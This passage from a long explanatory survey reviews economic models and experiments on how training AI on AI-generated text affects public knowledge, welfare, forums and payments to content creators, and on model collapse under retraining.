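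Such a study would not directly show whether the elasticity is above 4. Kallel and El Louadi define elasticity as how strongly effort responds to AI accuracy, but the threshold of 4 applies to how strongly effort responds to its return. Converting one into the other requires knowing how much each improvement in advice reduces that return. They acknowledge that their design would measure only the short-run response of visible contributions, while a collapse depends on what people do over many years.

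### AI that discovers general knowledge

Kallel and El Louadi think the model's weakest point is its assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, and cite AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures as a counterexample. The synthetic-data extension drops that assumption but keeps the AI's contribution fixed as advice becomes more accurate. If the contribution grows with accuracy, public knowledge can rise even while people learn less.

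In the example, an AI without help from people would have to add about 12 units per round to match the public knowledge that the best cap preserves. That is an eighth of what people contribute without AI. Advice with a precision of 2.3 would then give a welfare of at least 0.86, compared with 0.81 under the cap, and restricting it would make people worse off.

AI can contribute new knowledge in mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues cite systems that search for faster ways to multiply matrices and others that write proofs for a computer program to check. They expect AI to produce new knowledge most easily where such checks exist. A proved theorem also never goes out of date, whereas medical practice and software keep changing, and checking a new claim about them often takes a trial or someone who has run into the fault. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence that AI can replace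 what people learn in medicine and software.

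## A model of the welfare cost of training on AI output

In the knowledge-collapse model by Acemoglu and colleagues, AI advice stays equally accurate even after people stop learning. The collaboration game model, published in April 2026, instead assumes that AI gets worse as more people use it, because later versions train on the output of earlier ones. It therefore models contamination of training data rather than scarcity. Its main result is that AI can leave everyone worse off even though the first users gain and later users have no reason to stop.

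### How the game works

People meet in random pairs to do a joint task, such as writing a guide to a software library. Each person does their part by hand, delegates it to AI or does nothing. Work by hand produces a benefit *b* and costs the worker *c_h* in effort. AI produces a benefit *a* and costs its user *c_a*, which is less than *c_h*. Each person's payoff is half the pair's combined benefit minus their own cost.

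The quality of AI work depends on the fraction *x* of people who use AI:

*a* = *b* − *mx*

AI starts out as good as human work, and *m* is how much quality it loses if everyone uses it. People tend to copy whoever is doing better, so an option spreads as long as its payoff is above average. Welfare is the average payoff once the share of people using each option has settled.

### Four kinds of task

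A person who works by hand bears the full cost *c_h* but receives only half of *b*. Without AI, everyone therefore works when the incentive is strong (*b* > 2*c_h*), and nobody does when it is weak (*b* ≤ 2*c_h*).

Collapse is weak if AI remains worth using when everyone uses it, and strong if quality would fall so far that some people would rather work by hand or do nothing. The table gives the long-run outcome for each combination, provided AI is worth using at its best (*b* > 2*c_a*). Busy-work and poetry are examples from the model, and the other two tasks are illustrations.

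| Incentive | Collapse | Task | Long-run outcome | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | Busy-work, such as meeting minutes | Everyone uses AI | *b* − *m* − *c_a* (gain) |
| Weak | Strong | Documenting a little-used program | Some use AI, others do nothing | *c_a*(*b* − 2*c_a*)/*m* (gain) |
| Strong | Weak | Fixing a bug when tests can check the fix | Everyone uses AI | *c_h* − *c_a* − *m* (gain or loss) |
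| Strong | Strong | Poetry | Some use AI, others work by hand | −2(*c_h* − *c_a*)²/*m* (loss) |

When the incentive is weak, AI always helps because nobody would do the task otherwise. When the incentive is strong and collapse is weak, each person saves *c_h* − *c_a* in effort and produces work that is worse by *m*. Welfare falls if *m* is greater than the saving, but people keep using AI until *m* is twice the saving, because their partners bear half the loss in quality.

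### Why welfare falls when people mix AI and human work

The main theorem covers tasks that people would do anyway and for which human and AI work coexist in the long run. The proof has three steps.

1. Both options must give the same payoff, or people would keep switching. A person who switches to AI saves *c_h* − *c_a* and bears half of the drop in quality, so (*b* − *a*)/2 = *c_h* − *c_a*.
2. The full drop in quality is therefore 2(*c_h* − *c_a*), twice what the user saves. Each AI user reduces the total payoff by *c_h* − *c_a*.
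3. Average welfare falls by *x*(*c_h* − *c_a*). With *a* = *b* − *mx*, the first step gives *x* = 2(*c_h* − *c_a*)/*m*, and the loss is 2(*c_h* − *c_a*)²/*m*.

The first two steps do not use the straight-line formula for quality, so welfare falls whatever the shape of the decline. The mix is stable as long as quality falls as use rises at that point.

In the model's numerical example, *b* = 4.5, *c_h* = 2, *c_a* = 1.5 and *m* = 2. The table shows the results as AI spreads.

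| Share using AI | AI quality | Payoff from working by hand | Payoff from using AI | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 12.5% | 4.25 | 2.48 | 2.86 | 2.53 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 2.44 | 2.69 | 2.50 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The first person to use AI gains 0.5. Welfare peaks when one person in eight uses AI, but users still do better than everyone else, so AI use keeps spreading. It stops when half the population uses AI, with welfare at 2.25 instead of 2.5. Someone who went back to working by hand at that point would gain nothing.

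Whenever the two kinds of work coexist under the straight-line formula, the share using AI is four times the best share. It doubles once because people ignore the loss they impose on their partners, and again because they ignore how their use lowers the quality that other AI users get.

### When habits carry AI into other tasks

In a second version of the game, people divide their time between busy-work and poetry. Both tasks have *b* = 3, *m* = 1.5 and *c_a* = 0.7, but working by hand costs 1.8 for busy-work and 1 for poetry. If people choose separately for each task, everyone uses AI for busy-work and 40 percent use it for poetry. When they split their time evenly, AI then raises welfare from 1.00 to 1.34.

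If habit makes people do both tasks the same way, the saving on busy-work leads them to use AI for poetry too. The share using it rises to 93 percent, and welfare is 0.95, compared with 1.60 without AI, a loss of 0.65. The loss grows with the share of time people spend on busy-work until that share reaches about 56 percent, even though AI would be beneficial for busy-work alone.

Most of that loss depends on what habit does in the world without AI. There, it makes people do busy-work by hand, which benefits everyone but which nobody would choose individually. If habits formed only around AI, the right baseline would be 1.00, and AI would lower welfare by only 0.05. Habit would still do harm, turning a gain of 0.34 into that small loss.

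Harmful spillover can occur even when people are able to depart from their habits. In simulations where people could treat the tasks differently at a switching cost, 0.02 was enough for some spillover to appear. At 0.2, the results were almost the same as when people could not switch at all.

### The loss depends on sharing

If people kept the whole benefit of their own work, the theorem would no longer hold. Human and AI work would coexist only when *b* − *c_h* = *a* − *c_a*, so everyone would get exactly what they had without AI. Overusing AI would cancel its benefit but do no further harm. A programmer who fixes her own code is closer to this case than two people who write a guide together. An employer who can judge the quality of each person's work could also reduce the problem by rewarding good work.

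However, welfare can fall even without model collapse. Suppose AI quality in the numerical example were fixed at 3.75. Everyone would use AI, since each person would save 0.5 and bear only half of the 0.75 drop in quality. Welfare would be 2.25, the same as with collapse. Collapse matters because an AI that starts out as good as people can decline until its use lowers welfare.

The game also leaves out people who use AI for suggestions and still do most of the work themselves. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who learn a skill by copying the best person they can find. Using AI as a substitute halves both the average copying error and the spread of results, while using it as an aid cuts the error by 20 percent and the spread by 5 percent.

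Using AI as a substitute gives better results at first, but the group that uses it as an aid does better after 18 generations, because progress depends on the rare person who surpasses the one they copied. The harm comes from less variety in human work rather than from worse AI. Substitution still wins when individuals compete in one large population, so offering a better way to use AI doesn't by itself solve the problem. Using AI as an aid can win if people learn mainly within separate groups and successful groups spread their habits. These results depend on assumptions about AI's effects.

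### If AI can be better than people

In the game, AI work is never better than human work, but the theorem holds without this assumption. If AI in the numerical example started at a quality of 5 instead of 4.5 and lost quality at the same rate, it would still spread until its quality fell to 3.5. By then, 75 percent of people would be using it, and welfare would be 2.125, lower than before.

The effect on welfare depends on how good AI remains when everyone uses it. If its quality stays above 4, welfare rises. If its quality ends up between 3.5 and 4, everyone still uses AI, but welfare falls. If its quality would drop below 3.5, some people go back to working by hand and the theorem applies.

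AI can also improve by training on its own output. *Generative AI and Data Quality* gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. When quality rises with use, a mix of human and AI work is unstable, because any increase in AI use makes AI more attractive. In the paper's simulation of this case, a 5 percent fall in the cost of AI moves the economy from no AI use to full use, and the quality of the data improves.

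### If old data stays available

Quality in the game depends only on how many people use AI now. Research on model collapse often makes a similar assumption, that each new model trains only on its predecessor's output. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) object to that assumption in *Position*. In practice, developers keep old human text, add new human and machine text, and filter the result.

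Old text can delay the loss but not prevent it. Suppose the developer in the numerical example starts with as much human text as people produce in 100 rounds, output per round stays constant, and quality depends on AI's share of the whole stock. If people adjust immediately, everyone uses AI for the first 100 rounds. Welfare starts at 3.0, falls below 2.5 after about 33 rounds and reaches 2.0 in round 100, when AI text makes up half the stock. Half the population then goes back to working by hand, and welfare settles at 2.25. If people produced ten times as much text per round with AI, AI text would make up half the stock after 10 rounds instead of 100.

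The calculation assumes that a given share of AI text does the same damage however much human text there is. Schaeffer and colleagues cite mathematical results in which a model's average error stays below a fixed limit as data accumulates, even though human text's share of the data shrinks toward zero. The error could still be large enough for the theorem to apply, since quality in the example only has to fall from 4.5 to 3.5.

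*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proves a stronger result for the simple task of repeatedly estimating a bell curve from mixed data. With any fixed share of real data above zero, the estimates eventually converge on the true curve, although more slowly when the share is small. If the same held for chatbots, training on a mix of human and AI work would cause no permanent loss of quality, and the theorem would not apply. But the bell curve never changes, whereas the right answers to questions about software libraries do, and a model that learns slowly could stay permanently out of date.

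*Generative AI and Data Quality* models a changing world where old data gradually loses its value. The model's AI relies heavily on historical data, so its output mostly repeats what that data already contains. After a sharp fall in the cost of AI, AI's share of production rises to nearly 100 percent, then settles at 70 to 75 percent as the data gets worse. This result depends on an estimate that AI's own signals are only 8 percent as precise as people's. The estimate comes from image models trained entirely on their predecessors' output, the set-up Schaeffer and colleagues consider unrealistic.

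They expect models to lose some rare material but cannot say how much or how quickly. The collaboration game has a single measure of quality, so it cannot represent a model that still handles common bugs well but has become worse at unusual ones.

### If developers filter their data or keep an older model

A filter that removes AI text from the training data makes collapse milder by reducing *m*. Because *m* is in the denominator of the theorem's formula, reducing it makes the loss larger until everyone uses AI. The table shows this for the numerical example.

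| Quality lost at full use (*m*) | Share using AI | AI quality | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 3.5 | 2.38 |
| 2 | 50% | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 100% | 3.5 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 4.0 | 2.50 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 4.3 | 2.80 |

A filter that halves *m* from 2 to 1 doubles the loss, because the better AI attracts more users until its quality falls back to 3.5. The filter has to cut *m* by more than 62.5 percent to do better than no filter, and by more than 75 percent to raise welfare above the level without AI. Detecting and labelling AI text, which are often proposed as remedies, could therefore lower welfare in this game if they worked only moderately well.

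If the task never changes, a developer can keep offering the first model, so quality need not fall below 4.5, and welfare rises to 3.0. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It could therefore go back to an earlier model, but that model's training data would contain nothing about a library released later. An outdated model with a quality of 3.6 would still be good enough for everyone to use, but it would reduce welfare to 2.1, below the 2.25 that people get without it.

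### What a fee would change

Nobody sets a price in the collaboration game. In the numerical example, a tax of 0.375 on each use of AI would lower the share of users to the best level, 12.5 percent. If the government returned the tax revenue to everyone, welfare would be 2.53.

A single company that could add a fee at no cost to itself would earn the most in the long run by charging 0.25. A quarter of people would then use AI. Total welfare, including the company's revenue, would be 2.5, the same as without AI. The company would receive 0.06 of this and everyone else 2.44. The company would have a reason to protect the quality of its product, but not to consider the loss that users impose on their partners.

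In *Generative AI and Data Quality*, a monopolist restricts AI use too much. Users in the model differ in how much it costs them to work without AI, so the company can profit from a high price that excludes some people who would benefit. Under perfect competition, the price falls to the cost of supplying AI, and no company limits use to protect the data they will all need later.

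## Rival chatbots, and forums that bargain over their data

A programmer whose chatbot won't answer a question about a new library can ask another chatbot. If she posts on the forum instead, every AI company can train on her post. The company that withholds answers is therefore the only one to lose revenue, but its competitors get the data too. Taitler and Ben-Porat raise this problem but don't model it. They write that all companies would gain from fresh posts, yet none may be willing to lose users to its competitors to get them.

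### Two chatbots and one forum

Adding a second, identical chatbot to the three-round example shows how this can happen. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any of the papers. Accuracy, forum quality and user sensitivity stay the same, and both companies train on every forum post. Each company's revenue in a round is its share of users raised to the power 2.5. When one chatbot refuses a user, the user chooses between the rival and the forum by the logit rule.

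In round one, neither chatbot has any knowledge yet, so 21 percent of users try each of them and 58 percent go straight to the forum. If only one company stays silent, 27 percent of the users it leaves without an answer turn to the rival, and the rest post their question on the forum. The table shows what a company earns over the three rounds, depending on what it and its rival do in round one.

| | Rival answers | Rival stays silent |
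|---|---|---|
| Company answers | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| Company stays silent | 0.147 | 0.167 |

The two companies face a prisoner's dilemma. A company earns more by answering, whatever its rival does, so both answer and each earn 0.154. They would earn 0.167 apiece if both stayed silent.

If only one company stays silent, it loses 0.021 in round one and earns back only 0.013 later. Its rival gains the same 0.013 from the better data, plus 0.017 from the users it picks up in round one.

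Losing users to the rival is the smaller part of the problem. Even if every refused user went to the forum, the silent company would earn 0.151, still less than by answering. But if it alone could train on the extra posts from round one, it would earn 0.165 by staying silent, even while losing some users to the rival. Taitler and Ben-Porat suggest that a forum could credit such posts to the company that sent the users, for use in its retraining. That would be hard to enforce for posts that anyone can read.

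Withholding answers is also less profitable when two competing companies both do it. If revenue were the square of the user share, a chatbot with no rival would gain 3 percent from the silent round, but two competing chatbots that both stayed silent would earn no more than if both had answered.

With the power of 2.5, a regulator who ordered both companies to stay silent in round one would raise each company's revenue by 8 percent. Users' total welfare would rise from 1.33 to 1.76 if users who choose a worse option do so by mistake. If their choices reflect real tastes, welfare would fall slightly, from 2.91 to 2.85.

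The companies might both withhold answers without being ordered to, because new topics keep appearing and each could stop withholding if the other did. But neither can easily tell whether its rival withheld an answer or didn't have one.

### Why a forum might pay to share its data

An AI company that needs data on a new library can also hire programmers to write that data, which changes what a forum's data is worth. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) models a firm that owns content and an AI company that competes with it for users.

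The firm moves first and chooses what fraction α of its data to share, at a fixed price per unit. The AI company has to take everything the firm offers. It then decides how much data, *x*, to buy from outside experts. A user goes to the firm only if the AI company has what she needs from neither source, so the firm's share of users is

(1 − α)(1 − *x*)

In the paper's example, either side would earn 1 from having all the users, and expert data costs 0.32 per unit. The firm pays the AI company 0.1 per unit to take its data, instead of being paid for it.

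If the firm shares nothing, the AI company buys a full unit of expert data, wins every user and earns 0.68, while the firm earns nothing. If the firm shares 68 percent of its data, the AI company serves 68 percent of users without buying any. A unit of expert data would then bring in only 0.32 more, which is what it costs, so the AI company buys none. The firm keeps 32 percent of users and pays 0.068, so it earns 0.252 and the AI company earns 0.748.

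Taitler (2026) calls this outcome the "costly equilibrium" in *Economics of Content Creation With Generative AI*. The firm pays to make its competitor better informed because the competitor would otherwise become even better informed.

If the AI company paid for the firm's data, it would earn less than the 0.68 it can earn with experts alone, so both sides can gain only if the data is free or the firm pays the AI company to take it. But a higher fee doesn't always help the AI company. At 0.3 per unit, the firm would share only 35 percent of its data, and the AI company would buy the rest from experts and earn 0.67.

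These results assume that expert data can fully replace the firm's data. Taitler and colleagues show that when the two sources overlap less, both sides can gain from a deal in which the AI company pays, as in real licensing deals.

If experts cost 0.8 instead of 0.32, the firm would need to share only 20 percent of its data to stop the AI company from hiring any, and would keep 80 percent of users. A forum may therefore have a stronger bargaining position on a library so new that few people outside the forum know the answers.

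The model treats the firm's data as an existing stock. But a forum that keeps only a third of its users may also get fewer new posts, so counting only the fee and the lost visits could understate its loss from sharing.

### Passing on questions instead of users

In the exchange that Fono and colleagues propose, the company sends questions to the forum rather than sending users there, and neither pays the other. They leave out money for two reasons. Volunteers answer questions for recognition and a sense of community, and may stop if they see the forum selling their work. A forum that depends on an AI company's payments may also start to serve the company's interests instead of its members'.

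Fono and colleagues tested the exchange on about 396,000 questions posted between July 2024 and July 2025 on five Stack Exchange sites. Four fifths came from Stack Overflow, and the rest from sites about mathematics, Ubuntu, English and LaTeX. They used three models as the chatbot: Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B tuned to follow instructions. They chose questions too recent for these models to have trained on.

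Each week for a year, the company could submit 100 questions from a pool of 376 to 5,800, and the forum could publish at most 50 of them. The company valued a question by its perplexity, or how badly the model predicted the question's first 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). The forum valued a question by its views, which it had to predict from the text. It accepted only questions that looked very likely to be popular. About 86 percent of the questions its predictor picked were popular, but it missed more than half of the popular ones.

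The two sides' preferences were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.06 between perplexity and views.

The table compares two ways for the company to choose which questions to submit. It can submit those with the highest perplexity, or it can use the forum's past decisions to estimate each question's chance of acceptance and weight its perplexity by that chance. The percentages show how much of the value under full disclosure each side obtained.

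| Model | Highest perplexity: learning value | Highest perplexity: views | Allowing for acceptance: learning value | Allowing for acceptance: views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 50% | 31% | 63% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 26% | 51% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 40% | 25% | 53% | 59% |

Both the company and the forum benefited when the company learned what the forum accepts. Picking questions at random gave the forum 37 percent of the possible views and the company only about 15 percent of the learning value. A company that ignored the forum's preferences served the forum worse than random choice did.

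The true percentages may be somewhat higher. The best joint choice is too hard to compute exactly, so Fono and colleagues ran several quick methods and compared each side's result with the best that any of them achieved for that side, even when no single method achieved both of those results.

Readers' interests also changed quickly. A popularity predictor trained once at the start did worse than chance by the end of the year, so the simulated forum retrained its predictor every 13 weeks.

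Some sample questions suggest that the two sides' interests may be closer on new subjects. Questions with very high perplexity and very high view counts included some about new AI tools, such as an error when running Claude Code through Amazon's cloud service. Some questions with high perplexity but few views had vague titles, such as "GitHub uploaded file output trouble", and would probably teach a model little. These examples were picked from the extremes, so they don't establish a general pattern.

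The simulation used only questions that people had chosen to post on a forum. Questions people ask a chatbot may be shorter or depend on private code, and volunteers may be less willing to answer a company than a fellow programmer. The models are also far behind today's, which would struggle with different questions. The percentages measure how well the two sides can agree on a list of questions, not how much a model would improve by training on the answers.

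Every rival could still use a published answer. But a company that forwards a question to a forum gives up much less than one that turns a user away, so it has less reason to wait for other companies to do it. Fono and colleagues simulate only one AI company, but they note that with several, each might change which questions it submits if it expects a rival to ask the same ones.

### A single buyer underpays for original work

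In *Market Design for AI*, Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) study what would happen if AI companies paid the people who write the content. They argue that giving creators strong property rights would not be enough, because a company with little competition would pay them too little.

In the model, each piece of content is an estimate of the best answer to a question, and the estimate is more precise when its creator puts in more effort. Creators can also share an error, such as a popular fix that doesn't quite work. This error affects some creators more than others and doesn't affect the most original ones. The company combines all the content, and its revenue equals the precision of the combined estimate.

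If the company can take content for free, creators make no effort, because payments from the company are the only reward for effort in the model. If it has to pay, it sets a price per unit of effort for each creator. An original creator's effort *h* adds *h* to precision and costs her *ch*²/2. The best level of effort for everyone together is *h* = 1/*c*, where one more unit costs her exactly what it adds.

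To get effort *h*, the company has to offer her *ch* per unit, or *ch*² in total. Its profit is therefore

*h* − *ch*²

This is highest at *h* = 1/(2*c*), half the best level. The company buys less effort because doing so lowers the price it pays for all of it.

Effort falls less among creators who share the common error. In a large market made up only of such creators, it is about 79 percent of the best level. Their work overlaps so much that the best level is already low, and if the company cut effort much below that, it would lose more in precision than it saved. Dai and colleagues use the term "originality penalty" for the fact that original creators' effort falls further below the best level than other creators' does. The term doesn't imply that original creators get a lower price.

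On a forum, an original creator would be a programmer who works out why a new library fails, rather than one who rewords a known fix. The underpayment depends on the AI company's power as a buyer, so competition between AI companies could reduce it. That would help creators who can charge for their work, even though competition also discourages companies from withholding answers to get free forum posts.

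In a second version of the model, creators rely on AI more as it improves, which makes their work more alike. The company pays everyone the same price because it can't easily tell who is original. As similar content accumulates, its value falls, which lowers the price for everyone, and original creators may leave. If they all leave, no amount of the remaining content can raise the AI's precision above a fixed limit.

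Suppose, for example, that the common error has a variance of 1 + *K*, where *K* is the AI's precision, and that every remaining creator takes on the full error. Then *K* cannot exceed 0.62 however much they write, whereas a single unit of original effort would give a precision of 1.

Dai and colleagues call this the "curse of precision", but it depends on the company paying every creator the same price. They acknowledge that if the company could pay according to originality, it could keep paying original creators well, and those creators would not leave.

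The proposed remedy is an intermediary that bargains for all creators together, much as music rights organisations do. The company would pay a fixed sum plus an amount per unit of effort. If *c* is 1, paying the original creator 1 per unit instead of 0.5 doubles her effort and raises the total gain, after her costs, from 0.375 to 0.5. The fixed sum then determines how she and the company split this gain. The proof assumes that the intermediary knows how much effort each creator makes and how original their work is, which would be hard to establish for millions of forum posts.

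### A bonus for work that people want

A website that hosts creators' work might reward whatever earns the most instead of judging originality. In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, Chaimanowong (2026) proposes a fixed bonus for every item whose revenue reaches a threshold, so the website doesn't have to detect AI-generated work.

In the model, a creator can make an item to her own taste at a cost or generate one with AI for free. The AI makes too many items in some styles and too few in others. Items in a scarce style have fewer competitors and earn more, so only they reach the threshold.

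Chaimanowong analyses a case with two equally popular styles. If the AI makes only 10 percent of its items in the second style, the paper's formulas and cost assumptions imply that, without a bonus for that style, 95 percent of creators use AI and about 14 percent of all items are in the second style. A bonus large enough to raise that share to 22 percent reduces AI use to 86 percent, and about 39 percent of the bonuses go to AI-generated items that happened to be in the second style.

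The bonus always raises the website's revenue by bringing the mix of items closer to what people want. Chaimanowong argues that it can also raise profit if the website keeps enough of that revenue. In the case with 10 percent, no bonus pays for itself unless the website keeps more than about 64 percent. Chaimanowong says large platforms typically keep 30 to 45 percent, and a website that keeps that share would lose money on the bonus even while attracting more human work.

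### How payment can replace creators' sales

Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) reach a less encouraging conclusion for people who want to keep selling their own work in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*. They model a website, such as a stock-photo library, that sells two creators' work alongside output from its own AI. The website trains the AI on both creators' work, but can no longer use a creator's work for training if she leaves.

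If creators aren't paid for training data, they earn only from their own sales. The website needs the weaker creator's data, so it keeps the price of creators' work low enough for her to sell something and stay. If the website has to share AI revenue with creators, that income is enough to keep her there, so the website can raise the price of creators' work and move buyers to its AI.

The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where the creators' work has qualities of 0.7 and 0.4 and the creators receive 30 percent of revenue.

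| | No payment for training data | AI revenue shared |
|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Price of AI output | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Buyers choosing the weaker creator | 5% | 0% |
| Buyers choosing the stronger creator | 35% | 8% |
| Buyers choosing AI | 60% | 93% |
| Weaker creator's gain after costs | 0 | 0.07 |
| Stronger creator's gain after costs | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Website's profit | 0.43 | 0.39 |
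| Buyers' gain | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| Total gain | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The AI is equally good and costs the same in both cases. Buyers lose because they either pay more for creators' work or switch to AI output, and the website charges them exactly what that output is worth to them. Creators gain even though their sales fall. The total rises slightly because AI output matches individual tastes better.

In this case, the website would share AI revenue only if a law required it. If creators' costs were about 1.6 times as high, it would share voluntarily, because keeping the weaker creator in business without sharing revenue would mean giving up too many AI sales.

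Luo and colleagues also consider AI that takes more effort to use. Payment still replaces the weaker creator's sales if the extra effort is moderate, but she can start selling again if it is large enough.

### Why these models disagree about payment

Creators face different choices in these models. In the model by Dai and colleagues, they decide how hard to work, so a higher price leads to better content. In the model by Luo and colleagues, the quality of each creator's work is fixed, and she decides only whether to stay and whether to share her data. Payment secures the data she already supplies but doesn't improve it. In Chaimanowong's model, creators decide whether to work by hand or use AI, and a bonus helps if it goes mainly to work that AI rarely produces.

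Creators' other income also matters. Without payment for training data, creators in the first model make no effort because they have no other reason to work, while those in the second carry on because they still sell to the public. If these creators cared about having an audience, or needed buyers' reactions to improve, losing their sales could eventually make their data worse, and the total gain from payment might disappear.

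Most people who answer questions on Stack Overflow receive neither kind of income. They answer for free, which the model by Dai and colleagues would not predict. Paying them might encourage them or, as Fono and colleagues fear, drive them away. Sharing AI revenue could keep a forum's website running after its readers had left, but volunteers who wanted their answers to help other people would then have less reason to write them.

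## What experiments show about training models on model output

Retraining experiments test how well models can learn from machine text instead of human posts. Quality falls quickly in some experiments and hardly at all in others, mainly because researchers handled the old human data differently.

### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

A bell curve, defined by its mean (its centre) and its variance (its spread), can stand in for the chatbot. The first model is the curve with the same mean and variance as 100 samples drawn from the true curve. The second model is fitted in the same way to 100 samples drawn from the first, and so on.

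Write σ² for the current curve's variance and *n* for the number of samples in a round. New samples lie at an average squared distance of σ² from the current mean. But they also have a mean of their own, which misses the current one by chance, with an average squared error of σ²/*n*. The next curve's variance measures distances from the samples' own mean, which makes it smaller by exactly that error. On average it is

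σ²(1 − 1/*n*)

With 100 samples, each round keeps 99 percent of the variance on average, and 100 rounds keep 0.99^100, or about 37 percent.

Now suppose that every sample stays in a pool, including the 100 real ones, and that round *t* fits the curve to the whole pool. The old samples have a variance of σ² around the current mean, and on average so do the new ones. But the new batch makes up only 1/*t* of the pool, so it moves the pool's mean only 1/*t* as far. The average squared shift is σ²/(*nt*²), and the next variance is on average

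σ²(1 − 1/(*nt*²))

With 100 samples a round, the factors are 1 − 1/100, 1 − 1/400, 1 − 1/900 and so on. They approach 1 so quickly that their product after 100 rounds is still 98.4 percent. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proves that the product never falls below sin(π/√*n*)/(π/√*n*), which is also 98.4 percent when *n* is 100. The bound holds even though the real samples' share of the pool shrinks toward zero.

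As the variance shrinks, rare values disappear first. On the true curve, about 4.6 percent of values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean (a standard deviation is the square root of the variance). On a curve with the same mean and 37 percent of the variance, only about 0.1 percent lie that far from the mean. The mean also drifts. After 100 rounds, its average squared error is 63 percent of the original variance if old samples are discarded and 1.6 percent if they are kept.

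A few runs with unusually high variance pull the average up to 37 percent. In a typical run, only about 13 percent of the variance is left. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, as statisticians often do when they calculate a variance, would keep the average at 100 percent, but a typical run would still end at about 36 percent.

Chance errors of this kind do little harm when samples are plentiful. With a million samples a round, the average variance would take about a million rounds to fall to 37 percent of its starting value. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar calculation for a model that repeatedly resamples a list of separate items. Given the roughly one quadrillion tokens of public text, they conclude that people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of a total collapse.

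### Discarding or keeping the original text

Language models can get worse much faster, because they also make errors that a larger sample does not remove. The best-known demonstration is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2024). The researchers took OPT-125M, an existing language model with 125 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on Wikipedia articles. They then fine-tuned the next model on the first one's output, and repeated the process.

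Schaeffer and colleagues report that in the 2023 preprint of this work, the models' perplexity on real text first rose, then fell and settled at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's level. Later models also produced text that the original model would never have produced. The main experiment discarded all the old text after each round, but in a variant that kept a random tenth of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

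Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared discarding old training text with keeping all of it. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories totalling 470 million tokens. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size, and the next model trained either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far.

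The table shows each model's loss on test stories, where lower is better. A loss of 1.82 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 16 percent, and a loss of 2.91 means 5 percent.

| Model | First model | Fourth, old text kept | Fourth, old text discarded | Tenth, old text discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, favouring likely words | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
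| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not tested |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not tested |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not tested |

In the second row, the models wrote their stories at a lower "temperature" setting, which makes a model choose its most likely words more often. Rare words and phrases then disappear sooner, and discarding old text does far more damage.

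Training that keeps old text also uses more text. To separate the two effects, Gerstgrasser and colleagues discarded the old stories but had the latest model write enough new ones each round to match the size of the accumulated pool. GPT-2's loss in the fourth round was then 2.18, so the amount of text accounts for about a third of the gap between 2.39 and 1.74.

The small improvement from 1.82 to 1.74 does not show that machine text is as useful as human text. The fourth model trained on four times as much text as the first, and nobody trained a comparison model on four times as many original stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written even the "real" stories, at kindergarten level, so they contained little rare knowledge for later models to lose.

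The results for images were more mixed. The researchers trained a series of models on about 160,000 photographs of faces. When they discarded old images, the models ended up producing almost the same face every time. When the researchers kept the old images, the error rose much more slowly, but the generated faces still lost minor details such as glasses. The last model could still represent glasses, since it reproduced them when given a photograph that included them, but it rarely generated them in new faces.

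Gerstgrasser and colleagues also explain the difference mathematically, for a model that fits a straight-line relationship. If each round discards the old data, errors add up, and after 100 rounds the total is 100 times the first model's error. If each round still discards the old data but generates a new set as large as the accumulated pool would have been, the error is about 5 times the first model's. If all the data is kept, it is about 1.6 times and can never exceed π²/6, or about 1.64. As with the bell curve, this limit exists because the batch from round *t* makes up only 1/*t* of the pool, so its contribution to the squared error is divided by *t*².

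### Keeping old text without training on all of it

If a company keeps all its old text, the pool of training data keeps growing, and the company may be unable to afford to train on all of it. Kazdan and colleagues therefore added a third arrangement, in which all data stays in the pool but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size.

Across five kinds of task, training on a random selection of the pooled data gave worse results than training on all of it, but better results than discarding old data. The error usually rose for a while and then levelled off. The share of human text in a random selection still falls over time, so a company that always included its old human text might get better results.

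They also repeated the comparison between keeping and discarding the original data, using larger models than those in the 2024 experiments. They fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on about 12,500 examples of helpful answers. Over ten rounds, the loss again rose when they discarded the original examples and held steady when they kept them.

Keeping old data does not guarantee stability for every kind of model. Kazdan and colleagues prove that one common way to estimate the shape of data, which blurs each data point by a fixed amount, eventually fails even if all the old data stays, because the blurring builds up from one model to the next. The error grows very slowly, and reducing the blur as the pool of data grows prevents it. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, likewise attribute the conflicting results to both the model's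 design and the proportion of real data.

### Eight meanings of "collapse"

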